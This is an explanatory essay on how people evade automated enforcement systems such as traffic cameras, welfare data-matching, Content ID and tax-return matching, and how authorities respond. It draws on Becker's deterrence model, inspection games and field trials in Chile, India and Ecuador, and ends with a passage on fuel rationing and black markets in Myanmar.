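# How people evade automated enforcement, and how authorities respond

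## What is automated enforcement, and what counts as evading it?

Automated enforcement is enforcement in which a machine does at least one of four steps: detecting a violation, identifying the violator, deciding guilt, and imposing the penalty. Traffic cameras are the most familiar example, and others include the computer matching of welfare claims against tax or bank records and the filters that video platforms run on uploads. Many of these systems do not use artificial intelligence (AI), but newer ones use it to interpret photographs, sound or text. Some people respond to automated enforcement by obeying the rules, while others try to evade it. Evasion means continuing a forbidden activity in a way that reduces the chance of being caught or the consequences. The authority then has to decide whether to improve the system, increase the penalties or tolerate the evasion.

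Legal scholars sometimes define automated enforcement more narrowly. In *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) require unattended sensors, an algorithm that determines that a crime has happened or is about to, and some action in response. They divide the process into surveillance, analysis and action, and their "analysis" covers both identifying the culprit and judging guilt. These two steps are better treated separately, because either can fail while the other works. In one case, a mistaken identification led directly to something very like punishment. Officers in Tennessee arrested Angela Lipps in July 2025 on fraud charges from North Dakota, more than a thousand kilometres away, after AI had linked her to the case. She stayed in jail until a judge dismissed the charges on December 24, as Vagle recounts in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and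 Policing Accountability*.

### Three systems, step by step

A speed camera system can automate every step of enforcement. The camera measures a car's speed, compares it with the limit and photographs the number plate. Software then looks up the registered owner and sends a fine. This process identifies the car but not the driver, so the law presumes that the owner is guilty unless he or she names someone else, as *AI Microdirectives Could Soon Be Used for Law Enforcement* (Penney and Schneier, 2023) points out.

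Cameras that detect phones and unfastened seatbelts need more human checking, because a photograph of a hand near a face doesn't prove much by itself. In the Australian state of Queensland, an AI system made 208.4 million assessments of such photographs in 2024 and passed only 2.7 million of them to staff at the camera supplier for review, according to the Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025). The state revenue office then checked again before it fined anyone. iTnews' *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks* puts the year's fines at 114,000, or about one for every 24 assessments that reached a human. This ratio can't be read as a simple error rate, because one photograph can produce more than one assessment and the supplier deliberately reviews a generous number while the software improves. Still, issuing a fine for every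 flag at that setting would have penalised many people wrongly. The motoring site WhichCar reports 137,000 manual reviews, which probably counts only the revenue office's check. If so, the office rejected about one in six of the cases that the supplier's staff had approved.

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much the deciding step matters in welfare data-matching. The scheme took a claimant's yearly income from the tax office, divided it by 26 and treated the result as the income for each fortnight. Where that differed from what the claimant had reported, the system raised a debt automatically. Suppose someone earned $26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for 13 fortnights with no earnings. The average is $1,000 a fortnight, so 13 honest reports of zero look like $13,000 of hidden income. Information Age's *Crude and cruel* reports that 526,000 people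 received debt notices. A royal commission later found "no meaningful human intervention" in how the department calculated and notified debts in the scheme's online phase, as quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023).

Britain's newer scheme keeps officials involved in decisions. Under a 2025 Act, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) can order banks to flag accounts that receive certain benefits and meet an indicator, such as a balance above £16,000. Sullivan explains in *Benefits and banks* (2026) that officials match the accounts to claimants, and must consider all the information they hold on a person before they suspend a benefit or change a decision. The DWP also promises that a human will take part in any later decision that may affect an award. Sullivan, who writes for the Child Poverty Action Group, is not much reassured, because the Act does not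 require anyone to make further enquiries and claimants cannot appeal against a suspension.

YouTube automates nearly all of its copyright enforcement. Rights holders supply reference recordings, and a system called Content ID computes a digital fingerprint of each and scans uploads for matches. In the second half of 2023, it made just over a billion claims by automatic detection, 99.63 per cent of the total, according to Google's *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*. The system also applies the penalty automatically, but the rights holder chooses in advance whether to block a matching video, collect its advertising revenue or merely track it (Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues, 2026, *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement*).

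Their audit, still a preliminary draft, found the matching largely accurate, but the system flagged nearly half of the uploads it should have left alone, often because the ownership records were incomplete or unverified. The fingerprint can identify a piece of music but not who has rights in it. Users disputed 0.51 per cent of claims in 2025, but given the audit, that figure is a poor guide to how many claims were wrong.

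### Deterrence and prevention

A fine sent by post is a form of deterrence, which discourages violations by punishing them afterwards. Prevention makes the violation impossible. For example, an upload filter can refuse a video before anyone watches it, and von Ungern-Sternberg (2025), in *Automated law enforcement*, describes a car that runs only for a driver who is fit and sober. A single system can enforce rules in more than one way. YouTube prevented over 4 million copies of removed videos from being uploaded in the second half of 2023, but most Content ID claims leave the video up and redirect the money it earns.

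Under deterrence, a person can still break the rule and risk being caught. Prevention uses a technical barrier to remove that option, so anyone who wants to evade the rule has to defeat the barrier or go where there isn't one. Prevention also stops violations that a society may later be glad of, and von Ungern-Sternberg mentions whistleblowing as an example. She worries more that technical barriers would replace a legal order that rests mostly on voluntary compliance and trust.

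### Becker's rule

Much of the economics of deterrence goes back to the American economist Gary Becker. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person commits an offence if the expected utility from it exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Write *Y* for the income from the offence, *f* for the penalty in money terms, *p* for the probability of conviction and *U* for the person's utility function. Then the expected utility of offending is

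*EU* = *p* · *U*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) · *U*(*Y*).

For someone who weighs only money, utility is simply the sum of money, and the right-hand side shrinks to *Y* − *pf*. If obeying brings in nothing, and if every violation that the authority detects leads to the penalty, the person breaks the rule when

*Y* > *pf*.

Here *p* is the detection rate, the probability that the authority catches a given violation, and the product *pf* is the expected penalty.

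Suppose speeding on a road saves a driver time worth $20, and the fine is $200. With a detection rate of 5 per cent, the expected penalty is $10, and the driver speeds. A camera that raises the rate to 25 per cent raises the expected penalty to $50, and the driver slows down. The authority could also reach $50 without the camera by raising the fine to $1,000. Both measures have the same effect on this driver, which makes higher fines tempting wherever detection is expensive. Becker noted that people with judicial experience generally thought certainty of conviction mattered more than severity of punishment, and added that no prominent theory helped explain why. He also listed "computer control", along with fingerprinting and wiretapping, among the technologies that make catching offenders cheaper.

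The rule leaves out a good deal, including habit and legitimacy. A driver who has taken the same road at the same speed for years doesn't calculate anything. People also often obey a rule they think is fair when nobody is watching, and resist one they think is unfair even when doing so hurts them. Becker did not deny any of this, but he left "willingness to commit an illegal act" in a catch-all variable beside *p* and *f*.

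If the system also fines people who obeyed, with probability *e*, then obeying has an expected cost of *ef*, and the condition for breaking the rule becomes *Y* > (*p* − *e*)*f*. A camera that catches 25 per cent of speeders but also fines 20 per cent of everyone else therefore deters no better than the old 5 per cent chance of being caught. That error rate is unrealistically high for a speed camera, but even at lower rates, each false positive, a case in which the system flags someone who broke no rule, reduces the reward for obeying.

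A driver may also be able to spend *h* per trip on hiding, which lowers the detection rate from *p* to *q*. Hidden speeding pays when *Y* > *qf* + *h*. If $5 a trip cuts the rate from 25 per cent back to 5, speeding costs $15 in total against a gain of $20, so the new camera leads the driver to hide instead of slowing down. Models in which inspectors and offenders adapt to each other start from this possibility.

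### How people adapt

The driver in the example has three choices. Real people have more.

| Response | What the person does | Example | Evasion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complying | Stops breaking the rule | A driver slows down for good on the road with the camera | No |
| Hiding | Carries on, but makes the act or the actor harder to detect | Traders in illegal goods take cash, which leaves no record | Yes |
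| Substituting | Takes up a different act or good that serves the same end | An offender switches to an offence with a lower expected penalty | Only if the replacement is also forbidden |
| Displacing | Commits the same violation at another place or time, by another method or through another person | A driver speeds on the next road, which has no camera | Yes |
| Bribing | Pays someone who controls one of the steps | A motorist pays a clerk to delete a fine | Yes |
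| Contesting | Challenges the penalty or the rule openly | A welfare claimant takes a Robodebt notice to a tribunal | No |
| Withdrawing | Leaves the monitored place or service, and gives up lawful activity there too | A user stops posting after a legal warning | No |
| Sabotage | Damages or disables the machine | Someone paints over a camera lens | Yes, if the violation continues |

The cash example comes from Becker. American currency in circulation fell relative to consumer spending for sixty years, then rose from 5 per cent of that spending in 1929 to 8 per cent in 1965. Becker attributed the reversal to an unusual increase in illegal activity. He fairly called this indirect evidence, since he was guessing at the cause from an aggregate figure.

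Contesting works slowly when each person has to do it alone. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* reports that Robodebt continued until 2019 despite numerous tribunal decisions against income averaging. The summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme records that a class action was settled in 2020, the same year as a decision to reduce every debt based on averaging to zero. People can also contest the use of the machines. In Arlington, Texas, activists collected more than 11,000 signatures to put red-light cameras on the ballot, and Hartzog and colleagues report that 59 per cent of voters supported a ban.

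Several of these responses look the same in an authority's own records. Recorded violations fall whether drivers slow down, hide successfully, move to an unwatched road or stop driving in the monitored area. Finding out whether a system made drivers obey therefore requires a measure of violations that does not come from the system.

### Arms race, escalation and tolerance

Three outcomes can follow once people begin to evade. One is an arms race, in which evaders adapt to each improvement in detection and enforcers improve detection in response. Evidence of an arms race would be dated records showing, over more than one round, that the detection rate rises after each upgrade and falls as users adjust. Google describes something similar on YouTube, where some channels alter their uploads to get past Content ID and the matching technology "must continually adapt". It gives no dates or detection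 rates, so an outsider cannot tell which side is gaining.

Escalation is a response to evasion that raises penalties, widens surveillance or bans the means of evading. A change in the law or the penalty schedule counts only if there is some sign that evasion prompted it. The British Act that opened bank data to the DWP also lets the department take overpayments directly from a person's account and ask a court to ban someone from driving if they owe at least £1,000. Those powers are harsh, but they are an escalation only if Parliament was responding to people who dodged repayment, not if it merely wanted cheaper debt collection.

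Tolerance is an authority's choice not to enforce a rule that it could enforce. It shows in violations that the authority has on file, or could easily record, and leaves unpunished. For example, red-light cameras often have a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds after the light changes, so a driver who crosses within it breaks the law but gets no ticket. An enforcement gap, meaning the difference between what the law forbids and what the authority punishes, does not prove tolerance, because the authority may lack the means to enforce the rule. Hartzog and colleagues would deliberately keep some inefficiency in the system.

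These outcomes can occur together. A record label that sets Content ID only to track matching videos is tolerating copying it has found, while Google keeps improving the matching to catch disguised clips.

### What AI adds

AI makes detection cheaper, and automation can reduce the cost of surveillance, analysis and enforcement to almost nothing per incident, as Hartzog and colleagues observed in 2015. It also makes accusations cheaper. Fifteen years ago, Google handled 250,000 copyright takedown notices in a year. In 2025, its search engine processed more than five billion removal requests, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA "Bot War"*. Many of those requests concerned pages that Google had never indexed.

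AI also lets machines use more kinds of evidence. A speed camera compares two numbers, as Robodebt did. The Queensland system classifies pictures, and software that processes language can be set to look for threats or fraudulent invoices, which no single measurement can identify.

AI also makes evasion easier, because someone with no particular skill can use a program to produce many altered versions of a text or image. In the speeding example, AI lowers both the authority's cost of raising *p* and the offender's cost *h* of lowering it again. The theory doesn't predict which cost falls faster.

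Machines could also issue the rules. Casey and Niblett (2017), in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, call these instructions "micro-directives". Lawmakers ordinarily choose between a rule, such as a limit of 100 kilometres an hour, which is clear but crude, and a standard, such as a duty to drive safely, which fits every case but leaves drivers unsure what it requires. Casey and Niblett foresee a system in which lawmakers would set the goal and machines would translate it into a vast catalogue of simple commands. Each person would receive the command that fits the moment, such as a limit of 62 kilometres an hour on a particular wet bend at a particular time.

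Penney and Schneier regard the automated takedown notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the American law on removing copyrighted material from websites, as an existing microdirective. It is an imperfect example because it arrives after the upload, usually comes from a rights holder's software, and lets the recipient reply that the material infringes nothing. They fear a version that the state would send before a person acts, with prosecutors able to use the person's failure to follow it as evidence. Penney's own empirical work found that personalised legal threats from an authority can make people less willing to speak or act freely, so such a system could lead many people who had no intention of breaking any law to withdraw from lawful activity.

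## When does better detection reduce violations, and when does it only change how people evade?

In Becker's rule, a higher detection rate makes a violation less attractive, and people either carry on or stop. If they can also adapt, a better detector may reduce violations, or people may commit about as many in a form that the detector misses. The outcome depends largely on how difficult or expensive it is to adapt and how quickly people learn to do it. Economists have modelled both, and field trials in Chile and India have measured how people respond. Those trials used human inspectors and police officers, so they apply to automated enforcement only by analogy. Researchers randomly assigned where enforcement took place, which makes it possible to separate its effect from other changes at the time.

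### A model of repeated redesign

In *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026) analyse an inspection game, a model in which one side decides how closely to check and the other decides whether to break the rule. The regulator first commits to a detection technology, and a firm then chooses whether to engage in harmful conduct. If the regulator detects and punishes the conduct, the firm can stop, or it can pay a redesign cost and switch to a modified violation, which the regulator has to detect afresh. For example, a company fined for a misleading subscription page can give up the practice or pay its designers for a new page that misleads customers in another way.

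The model limits sanctions, so the regulator cannot threaten a fine so large that nobody would risk it. Under that assumption, the game has three "Markov perfect" equilibria. In each, both sides' plans depend only on the current situation, and neither side could do better by changing its plan in any situation that could arise. In full compliance, the firm never breaks the rule. In "harm until recognition", it breaks the rule until the regulator catches it, and then stops. In persistent redesign, it pays for a new version after every sanction, and the harm continues indefinitely.

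Better AI monitoring can stop a firm from repeatedly redesigning a harmful practice to evade detection, but only if the regulator invests more than a certain threshold. Even then, the firm does harm until the regulator first catches it. Below the threshold, closer monitoring can create more work without reducing total harm, because the firm keeps replacing the versions the regulator catches. Jin and colleagues call this congestion.

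The threshold also moves. If the firm uses AI to make redesign cheaper, the regulator has to invest more to get the same result.

### An illustration with numbers

These numbers are illustrative and do not come from the paper. Suppose a violation earns a firm 100 a month, the fine is 150 and a redesign costs 120. Each month, after the firm has collected that month's earnings, the regulator detects the current version with probability *q*. On average, each version then lasts 1/*q* months and earns 100/*q*. Suppose also that the firm values money next year as much as money today.

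A firm that has just paid a fine can stop and earn nothing more. If it redesigns instead, it pays 120 now, earns 100/*q* on average and eventually pays another fine of 150. Redesign therefore pays when

100/*q* > 120 + 150 = 270,

which means when *q* is below about 0.37. The first violation needs no redesign, so it pays when 100/*q* > 150, or when *q* is below about 0.67. Above 0.67 the firm complies from the start. Between the two figures it breaks the rule, gets caught once and gives up.

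The table applies this to 100 identical firms over one year.

| Monthly chance of detection | Redesign cost | What each firm does | Months of violation, all firms | Cases in the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 120 | Redesigns after every fine | 1,200 | 120 |
| 0.3 | 120 | Redesigns after every fine | 1,200 | 360 |
| 0.4 | 120 | Stops after the first fine | About 250 | About 100 |
| 0.7 | 120 | Never starts | 0 | 0 |
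| 0.4 | 60 | Redesigns after every fine | 1,200 | 480 |

Raising *q* from 0.1 to 0.3 triples both the caseload and the fines collected, but leaves the harm to the firms' customers unchanged. A regulator that judged its new software by the number of cases would consider it a great success. Raising *q* from 0.3 to 0.4 removes about four-fifths of the harm and reduces the caseload by more than two-thirds.

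The last row assumes that AI halves the firm's redesign cost to 60. Redesign is then profitable as long as 100/*q* exceeds 210, so the lower threshold rises to about 0.48. A regulator that had raised *q* from 0.1 to 0.4 would again face persistent redesign, with four times its original caseload. The upper threshold stays at 0.67. If redesign became free, the lower threshold would also rise to 0.67, and firms would either comply or redesign for ever.

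The illustration holds *q* constant, although a regulator may learn something from each case. *Adaptive Antitrust Agency Enforcement and the Use of AI*, a law article that applies the same framework to competition law, emphasizes this learning most. It distinguishes detection from recognition and argues that an agency's success depends on how quickly it learns new patterns of conduct. In the illustration, the firm would stop after one fine if the regulator had a 0.3 chance of catching the first version and a 0.4 chance of catching the second. The article predicts the same contest over phishing, robocalls and investment scams, where the conduct is more clearly illegal and the perpetrators constantly adapt.

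Jin and colleagues find that when too few people are available to review the AI's flags, the false positive rate matters as much as the intensity of detection. Suppose the software flags half of the 100 violating firms each month and the reviewers can check 50 flags. If every flag is correct, *q* is 0.5 and firms stop after one fine. If the software also flags 50 innocent firms and the reviewers can't tell which flags to check first, they reach only 25 of the real violations. *q* then falls to 0.25, and redesign is worthwhile again.

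Competition agencies are already building such tools. Network Law Review's *Computational Antitrust*, which draws on contributions from 25 agencies, identifies the most common specific use as detecting bid rigging, in which supposed competitors secretly agree on who will win a contract. If the model is right, an agency that invests only a little could end up with more files and no less bid rigging. The model shows only that this can happen, and field evidence is needed to learn how often it does.

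### Hidden fish in Chile

Chile bans the fishing and sale of Pacific hake every September, when the fish reproduces. Consumers buy most of their hake at *ferias*, outdoor markets whose vendors move together between sites in a weekly circuit. In 2015 the national fisheries service, Sernapesca, let researchers randomly choose which circuits its inspectors would visit during the ban. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak 2022) reports the results. The trial assigned inspections to 83 of its 106 circuits. On each visit, two officials searched every fish stall. Vendors caught breaking the ban lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings.

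The researchers varied the schedule and frequency of inspections. Some circuits had a regular schedule, such as Monday and Wednesday at nine in the morning, while in others the day changed from week to week. Separately, some circuits had one visit a week and others had two.

To find out what vendors really sold, the team trained 29 mystery shoppers. Most were women in their forties, because most customers at the markets are women of about that age. The shoppers asked for hake even when none was on display. They didn't know which markets the inspectors were visiting, and the researchers never told the fisheries service which vendors had sold to them.

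Inspections lowered the chance that a stall was openly selling fresh hake by 17.8 percentage points relative to the control markets. When Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak also counted hake that vendors hid or described as frozen, the effect shrank to 13 points and was no longer statistically significant. Some vendors kept the fish out of sight and sold it on request. Others put fresh hake on ice and said it was left over from August. Selling frozen hake was also illegal in September, but inspectors were much less likely to fine anyone for it. Stalls without a freezer were, if anything, more likely to offer hake described as frozen.

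These habits spread during the month. By the end, nearly 70 per cent of the stalls still selling hake in inspected areas were hiding it or passing it off as frozen, and after a fourth visit almost all of them were. Once the programme had started, the shoppers saw neither practice in control markets more than ten kilometres from an inspected one. Six months later, with the ban over, they found no stalls hiding their fish.

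The next table gives the effects on sales of hake in any form, along with Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's estimates of the cost of saving one fish. The four types of inspection overlap because each circuit had both a schedule and a frequency.

| Treatment | Change in the chance that a stall sells hake, relative to control (percentage points) | Cost per fish saved |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable inspections | −19.2 | $4.51 |
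| Predictable inspections | −6.0 | $13.11 |
| Low-frequency inspections | −16.2 | $4.13 |
| High-frequency inspections | −7.0 | $17.79 |
| Consumer campaign alone | −13.1 | $4.98 |

The gap between unpredictable and predictable visits is statistically significant. Vendors who could foresee an inspection seem to have moved their illegal sales to other days and markets. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the main result, because the fisheries service chose which market in a circuit to visit, partly for convenience.

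The result on frequency is more surprising but less certain. Visiting twice as often appeared to have less than half the effect, but the difference could easily have arisen by chance (*p* = 0.28). Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak conclude that a regulator may do better by monitoring less than it could, even when monitoring is cheap. The trial is consistent with that advice but doesn't establish it.

Their model does explain how extra visits could backfire. Let *v* be what a vendor gains by selling hake, Ω the fine and *θ* the chance of a visit as the vendor estimates it. Selling openly is worth *v* − *θ*Ω. A vendor can also spend *c* on a defence such as hiding the fish, which avoids the fine with probability *g*, and then selling is worth

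*v* − *θ*(1 − *g*)Ω − *c*.

Every visit raises the vendor's estimate of *θ*, which discourages selling. It also teaches the vendor where inspectors look and what they let pass, which raises *g*, and vendors learn this sooner when visits are frequent. In Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's simulations, the fine is 18 times the average gain from selling and a defence costs a tenth of that gain. A vendor with the average gain and no way to escape the fine stops selling when the estimated chance of a visit exceeds 5.6 per cent. If the same vendor has learned to escape the fine seven times in ten, they keep selling until the estimate exceeds 16.7 per cent.

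In the simulations, frequent inspection does worse only between about the 12th and the 24th period. It then does better again, because vendors have learned all they can but still face a higher risk of a visit. Chile's ban lasted one month, which was too short for the comparison to reverse, but a camera that runs for years could operate long enough.

In the consumer campaign, Sernapesca sent letters and handed out flyers in randomly chosen neighbourhoods, asking people to respect the ban. This reduced hake sales about as much as the inspections did overall, and it cost less per fish ($4.98 against $6.05), although the estimate is imprecise. Vendors who faced only the campaign did not hide or disguise any fish, because shoppers who don't want hake in September won't buy it from a cooler either. The campaign lowered *v*, while inspection raised *θ*, and only a higher *θ* gives vendors a reason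 to adopt a defence. Combining the campaign with inspection worked no better than inspection alone.

The trial probably slightly understates how much the inspections reduced hake sales. Mystery shoppers recorded whether a stall had hake for sale but couldn't ask how much without arousing suspicion, so a vendor with a few hidden fish counted the same as one with a full counter. Vendors who hide their fish also lose customers. Fishermen whose villages supplied inspected circuits were 24 percentage points more likely than others to say they had earned less than in the previous September, which suggests that the inspections reduced how much hake vendors sold as well as how openly they sold it.

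Since 2016, the government has expanded its hake campaign and run similar ones for croaker, southern hake and sea urchin, according to *Protecting Fisheries through Enforcement and Information Campaigns in Chile* by J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials. The fisheries service also made its inspections of the most important markets less predictable.

### Checkpoints in Rajasthan

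Drivers can adapt even more simply by taking another road. Duflo, Banerjee and Keniston, with Nina Singh of the state police, tested how much this matters in the Indian state of Rajasthan (*The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, 2019). They randomly selected 123 of 183 police stations for a campaign of breath tests, according to J-PAL's *Deterring Drunk Driving in India*. Some of these stations put every checkpoint on the road where they expected to catch the most drunk drivers, while others rotated the checkpoints at random among the three most promising roads.

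Night accidents fell by about 17 per cent and night deaths by about 25 per cent. The paper's abstract gives these figures for the rotating checkpoints, but its introduction gives them for all the treated stations together. Either way, the improvement came mainly from the rotating checkpoints, and the fixed ones had no significant effect. Deaths during the day, when there was no checking, hardly changed.

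The number of arrests helps explain the difference. Fixed checkpoints stood on the best road for catching drunk drivers, so they should have caught more than the rotating ones. After the first two weeks they caught slightly fewer, and the number fell further as the police carried out more checks there. There was no similar fall at the rotating checkpoints. Many of the drivers had probably changed their route. An officer who saw only the arrests on the main road might have concluded that people were drinking less before they drove, but the accident figures give little support to that.

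Duflo and colleagues then used the data to fit a learning model in which drivers try roads partly to find out where the police are. They estimate that a single encounter with the police considerably changed a driver's beliefs about the most popular road. More checks on that road also reduced drunk driving on the second most popular one, but shifted some of it to the third. This partial displacement is consistent with the overall fall in deaths.

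How unpredictable checkpoints should be depends on what drivers already expect. Given what drivers believed at the start, the best campaign in the model is long and puts only 35 per cent of checkpoints on the most popular road, because the police first have to convince people that they are watching the other roads at all. If the police ran such campaigns regularly and drivers knew what to expect, the best campaign would last 21 days and put 75 per cent of checkpoints on the most popular road. Its main purpose would be to let everyone know that the crackdown had begun. These are simulations based on one state's drivers, so the exact percentages matter less than the contrast between them.

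### Changing what the machine measures

People can also evade enforcement without hiding, by changing what the authority's software measures. Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification. In the standard version, a designer chooses a rule that sorts people by measurable features, and the people learn the rule. If a better result is worth the effort or expense of changing their features, they change them just enough to pass.

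Suppose a system clears everyone who scores at least 50, being cleared is worth $20, and each extra point costs $2 to fake. Faking up to 10 points is then worthwhile, so anyone with a true score of 40 or more will pass. The designer can raise the cut-off to 60 so that only people with a true score of 50 or more will pass. But honest people with true scores from 50 to 59 now fail unless they fake points too. Someone with a true score of 55, for example, would have to pay $10 to fake five points. The designer does better to base the score on features that are expensive to fake, if there are any.

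Ecuador's tax authority faced a version of this problem when it began checking company tax returns by computer. Firms must list their purchases by supplier to deduct them, so the authority can add up what a company's customers say they bought from it. It also has data from card companies, customs and banks. In 2011 and 2012 it sent almost 8,000 notices to firms that had declared less revenue than these records implied, asking them to correct their returns. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) examines how the firms responded.

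Only 10 to 20 per cent of the firms filed a corrected return. Some notices never reached the right person, but most firms simply didn't comply, and legal constraints limited the authority's ability to prosecute them.

The firms that responded to the notices declared more revenue, but their taxable profit hardly changed because they also declared higher costs. When the notice stated the revenue that the authority had calculated, these firms raised their declared revenue by 93 cents for every dollar of the discrepancy, and 36 per cent matched the authority's figure exactly. When the notice gave no figure, they added only 36 cents per dollar. For every dollar of added revenue, they also declared 96 cents more in costs, most often under "Other Administrative Costs", which is hard to check.

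Carrillo and colleagues doubt that the firms had just carelessly forgotten some sales along with the costs of making them. More than a quarter of the notified firms had originally declared no revenue, and over half of the notices concerned gaps of more than $50,000. The notices were about past years, so the firms could change only what they declared.

Under-reporting revenue had probably also helped firms to avoid an audit. Officials said that the profit rate (profit as a share of revenue) was a key factor in choosing whom to audit, and many owners and accountants said they paid close attention to it. Suppose a firm has revenue of 1,000 and costs of 800, but wants to pay tax on a profit of 50 instead of 200. It could declare its true revenue and costs of 950, but its profit rate would then be a suspicious 5 per cent. Declaring revenue of 500 and costs of 450 gives the same profit at a less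 suspicious rate of 10 per cent, though the firm then has to leave out 350 of its genuine costs. In 26 per cent of all filings, firms declared lower costs than other parties' records implied.

Now the computer finds all of the missing 500 in revenue. The firm admits to it but adds 480 in costs, at the average Ecuadorian rate. Its taxable profit rises only from 50 to 70, so it still hides 130 and the tax authority recovers very little tax. The profit rate has dropped to 7 per cent, which makes the return look more suspicious, but somebody has to go through the receipts to prove anything.

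### Certainty and severity

The authority could also raise the penalty without changing the detector. In the illustration with the redesigning firms, a regulator that can't raise *q* from 0.1 could stop the redesigns by setting the fine above 880. Under Becker's rule the two approaches are interchangeable, but the simplest kind of inspection game gives one reason why judges may be right to put certainty first.

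Suppose an inspection costs the authority *k*, and catching a violator is worth *B* to it. If a share *r* of firms break the rule, an inspection is worthwhile only when *rB* is greater than *k*. If violations become more common than that, the authority inspects everybody and firms stop. If they become rarer, it stops inspecting and firms start again. The only stable rate of violation is

*r* = *k*/*B*,

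and the fine isn't in it. A higher fine frightens firms at first, the authority responds by inspecting less, and the violation rate ends up where it was. Cheaper inspection lowers *k*, and so it does reduce violations.

The result depends on the authority being free to relax enforcement, so it doesn't hold for a regulator that commits to a level of detection in advance, as in Jin and colleagues' model. Automation can help a regulator keep that commitment, because a camera keeps recording after violations become rare, whereas a manager might send human inspectors elsewhere.

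The field evidence is more informative about the certainty of punishment than about its severity. In Chile, every vendor faced the same $200 fine, and the researchers changed only the pattern of visits. Vendors already knew about the ban, and the main change from earlier years was that inspections became more regular. In Rajasthan, the researchers also varied the checks and left the penalties alone. Neither trial tested whether higher penalties, such as a $400 fine in Chile, would have worked as well as better-timed checks.

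Severity still seems to matter where there is some risk of being caught. Duflo and colleagues estimate that drivers in Rajasthan disliked being stopped so much that they stayed cautious long after the checkpoints had gone, even though they now thought a check was much less likely. The rotating campaign's effect on accidents lasted at least 90 days after the campaign ended.

The Ecuadorian authority e-mailed the firms to say that it had found a discrepancy, so a firm that read the message could be sure of detection but not of punishment. Most firms did nothing. Becker's formula combines detection and punishment in a single term, *p*, the probability of conviction. Software that detects more violations raises *p* only if officials can act on what they learn.

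To try to raise the risk of punishment, Brazil's environmental agency, IBAMA, uses satellite data and machine learning to predict where people will illegally clear forest in the Amazon up to 15 days in advance, according to Georgetown Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Compliance and Enforcement*. Govinda Terra, who works for the agency, explained that people have a reason to break the law when they stand to gain more from it than the fine would cost them. Under Becker's rule, the chance of having to pay the fine also matters, and a forecast raises that chance if inspectors can reach the place in time and the government collects the fine.

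### The conditions for success

An authority should therefore first examine what happens after it detects a violation. If it already finds more violations than it can punish, a better detector mostly adds to the backlog. Spending the same money on more reviewers, faster fine collection, or software that makes fewer false accusations would probably achieve more.

The improvement in detection also has to be large compared with the effort and expense of adapting to it. An agency without the resources to improve detection that much everywhere may do better to concentrate on one place. In the long run in Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's model, dividing scarce inspectors evenly between two markets deters nobody, while concentrating them on one market at least stops sales there, although vendors carry on in the other. In the short run, and with enough inspectors, spreading them out unpredictably is the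 better strategy in the model, and it worked in the Chilean trial.

A detector also has to cover what people would do instead. Ecuador's computers could check revenue but not most costs, so false reporting moved from revenue to costs. Carrillo and colleagues still think that third-party data could become useful as it covers more transactions and as tax authorities get better at checking the rest of the return. But wider coverage also puts more people who have done nothing wrong under surveillance. An authority that can reduce demand for what it forbids, as Chile did, may not need the extra coverage.

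To reduce violations, an enforcement system must also be hard for people to figure out. A fixed rule that gives an immediate answer, such as an upload filter, lets users learn from each refusal, much as the Chilean vendors learned from each visit. But software can also make its checks unpredictable by selecting cases at random, which costs almost nothing. The unpredictable inspections in Chile cost about 10 per cent more than the regular ones because Sernapesca had to keep staff on call.

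Finally, the authority needs to know when people have adapted, which it can't learn from its own case files. The Chilean inspectors would have seen hake disappearing from the counters, but only the mystery shoppers asked what was in the back. A tax office can do something similar by fully auditing a random sample of returns, including those its software has cleared. If the software's detection rate is rising but the audits find as much unpaid tax as before, firms have changed how they evade without paying more tax.

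## Why does rationing create informal markets, and do digital ration systems stop them?

A government usually rations a good when it holds the price so low that people want to buy more than is available. Some of them would pay well above the official price, so anyone who can buy the good officially can resell it at a profit. This resale is one kind of informal market, which is trade outside the rules that govern price, quantity or permission to sell. Most people call an informal market in rationed goods a black market.

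In the Second World War, governments tried to control this trade with paper coupons. In 2026, after the war in Iran disrupted fuel supplies, Myanmar and Sri Lanka used QR codes instead. A filling station scans the code to check how much fuel a vehicle has already bought. The scan automatically detects attempts to exceed the ration and prevents the sale if staff act on the result.

### What a low official price pays for

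In Myanmar, a litre of petrol cost around 2,800 kyat ($0.70) at filling stations in March and up to 10,000 kyat ($2.50) on the informal market, according to *New fuel rationing measures in Myanmar drives many to black market* (2026) by DVB, an independent Burmese news organisation registered in Thailand. Anyone who bought a litre at a station and resold it on the informal market could therefore make up to about 7,200 kyat.

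That margin can pay for several kinds of evasion. If a station attendant sells a litre off the books for 6,000 kyat, the attendant keeps 3,200 and the buyer saves 4,000 compared with the informal price. Both gain, so neither has a reason to report the other. A private car's quota was 12 litres a day, so a driver who resold all of it would make up to 86,400 kyat a day. A forged document that unlocked the same quota would be worth as much. An official who could block any of these deals could ask for a share.

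Part of the margin compensates sellers for the risk of punishment. If a seller's expected penalty is 2,000 kyat a litre, then 2,000 of the 7,200 only offsets that. The economic historian Hugh Rockoff, in an Econlib article on price controls, explains that informal prices can exceed even the free-market price, because buyers are unusually desperate and sellers charge for this risk. So petrol in Myanmar would not necessarily have cost 10,000 kyat without rationing. A crackdown can therefore enrich the sellers it doesn't reach. If it frightens off ordinary dealers and the price rises, a dealer with friends in the police earns more on every litre.

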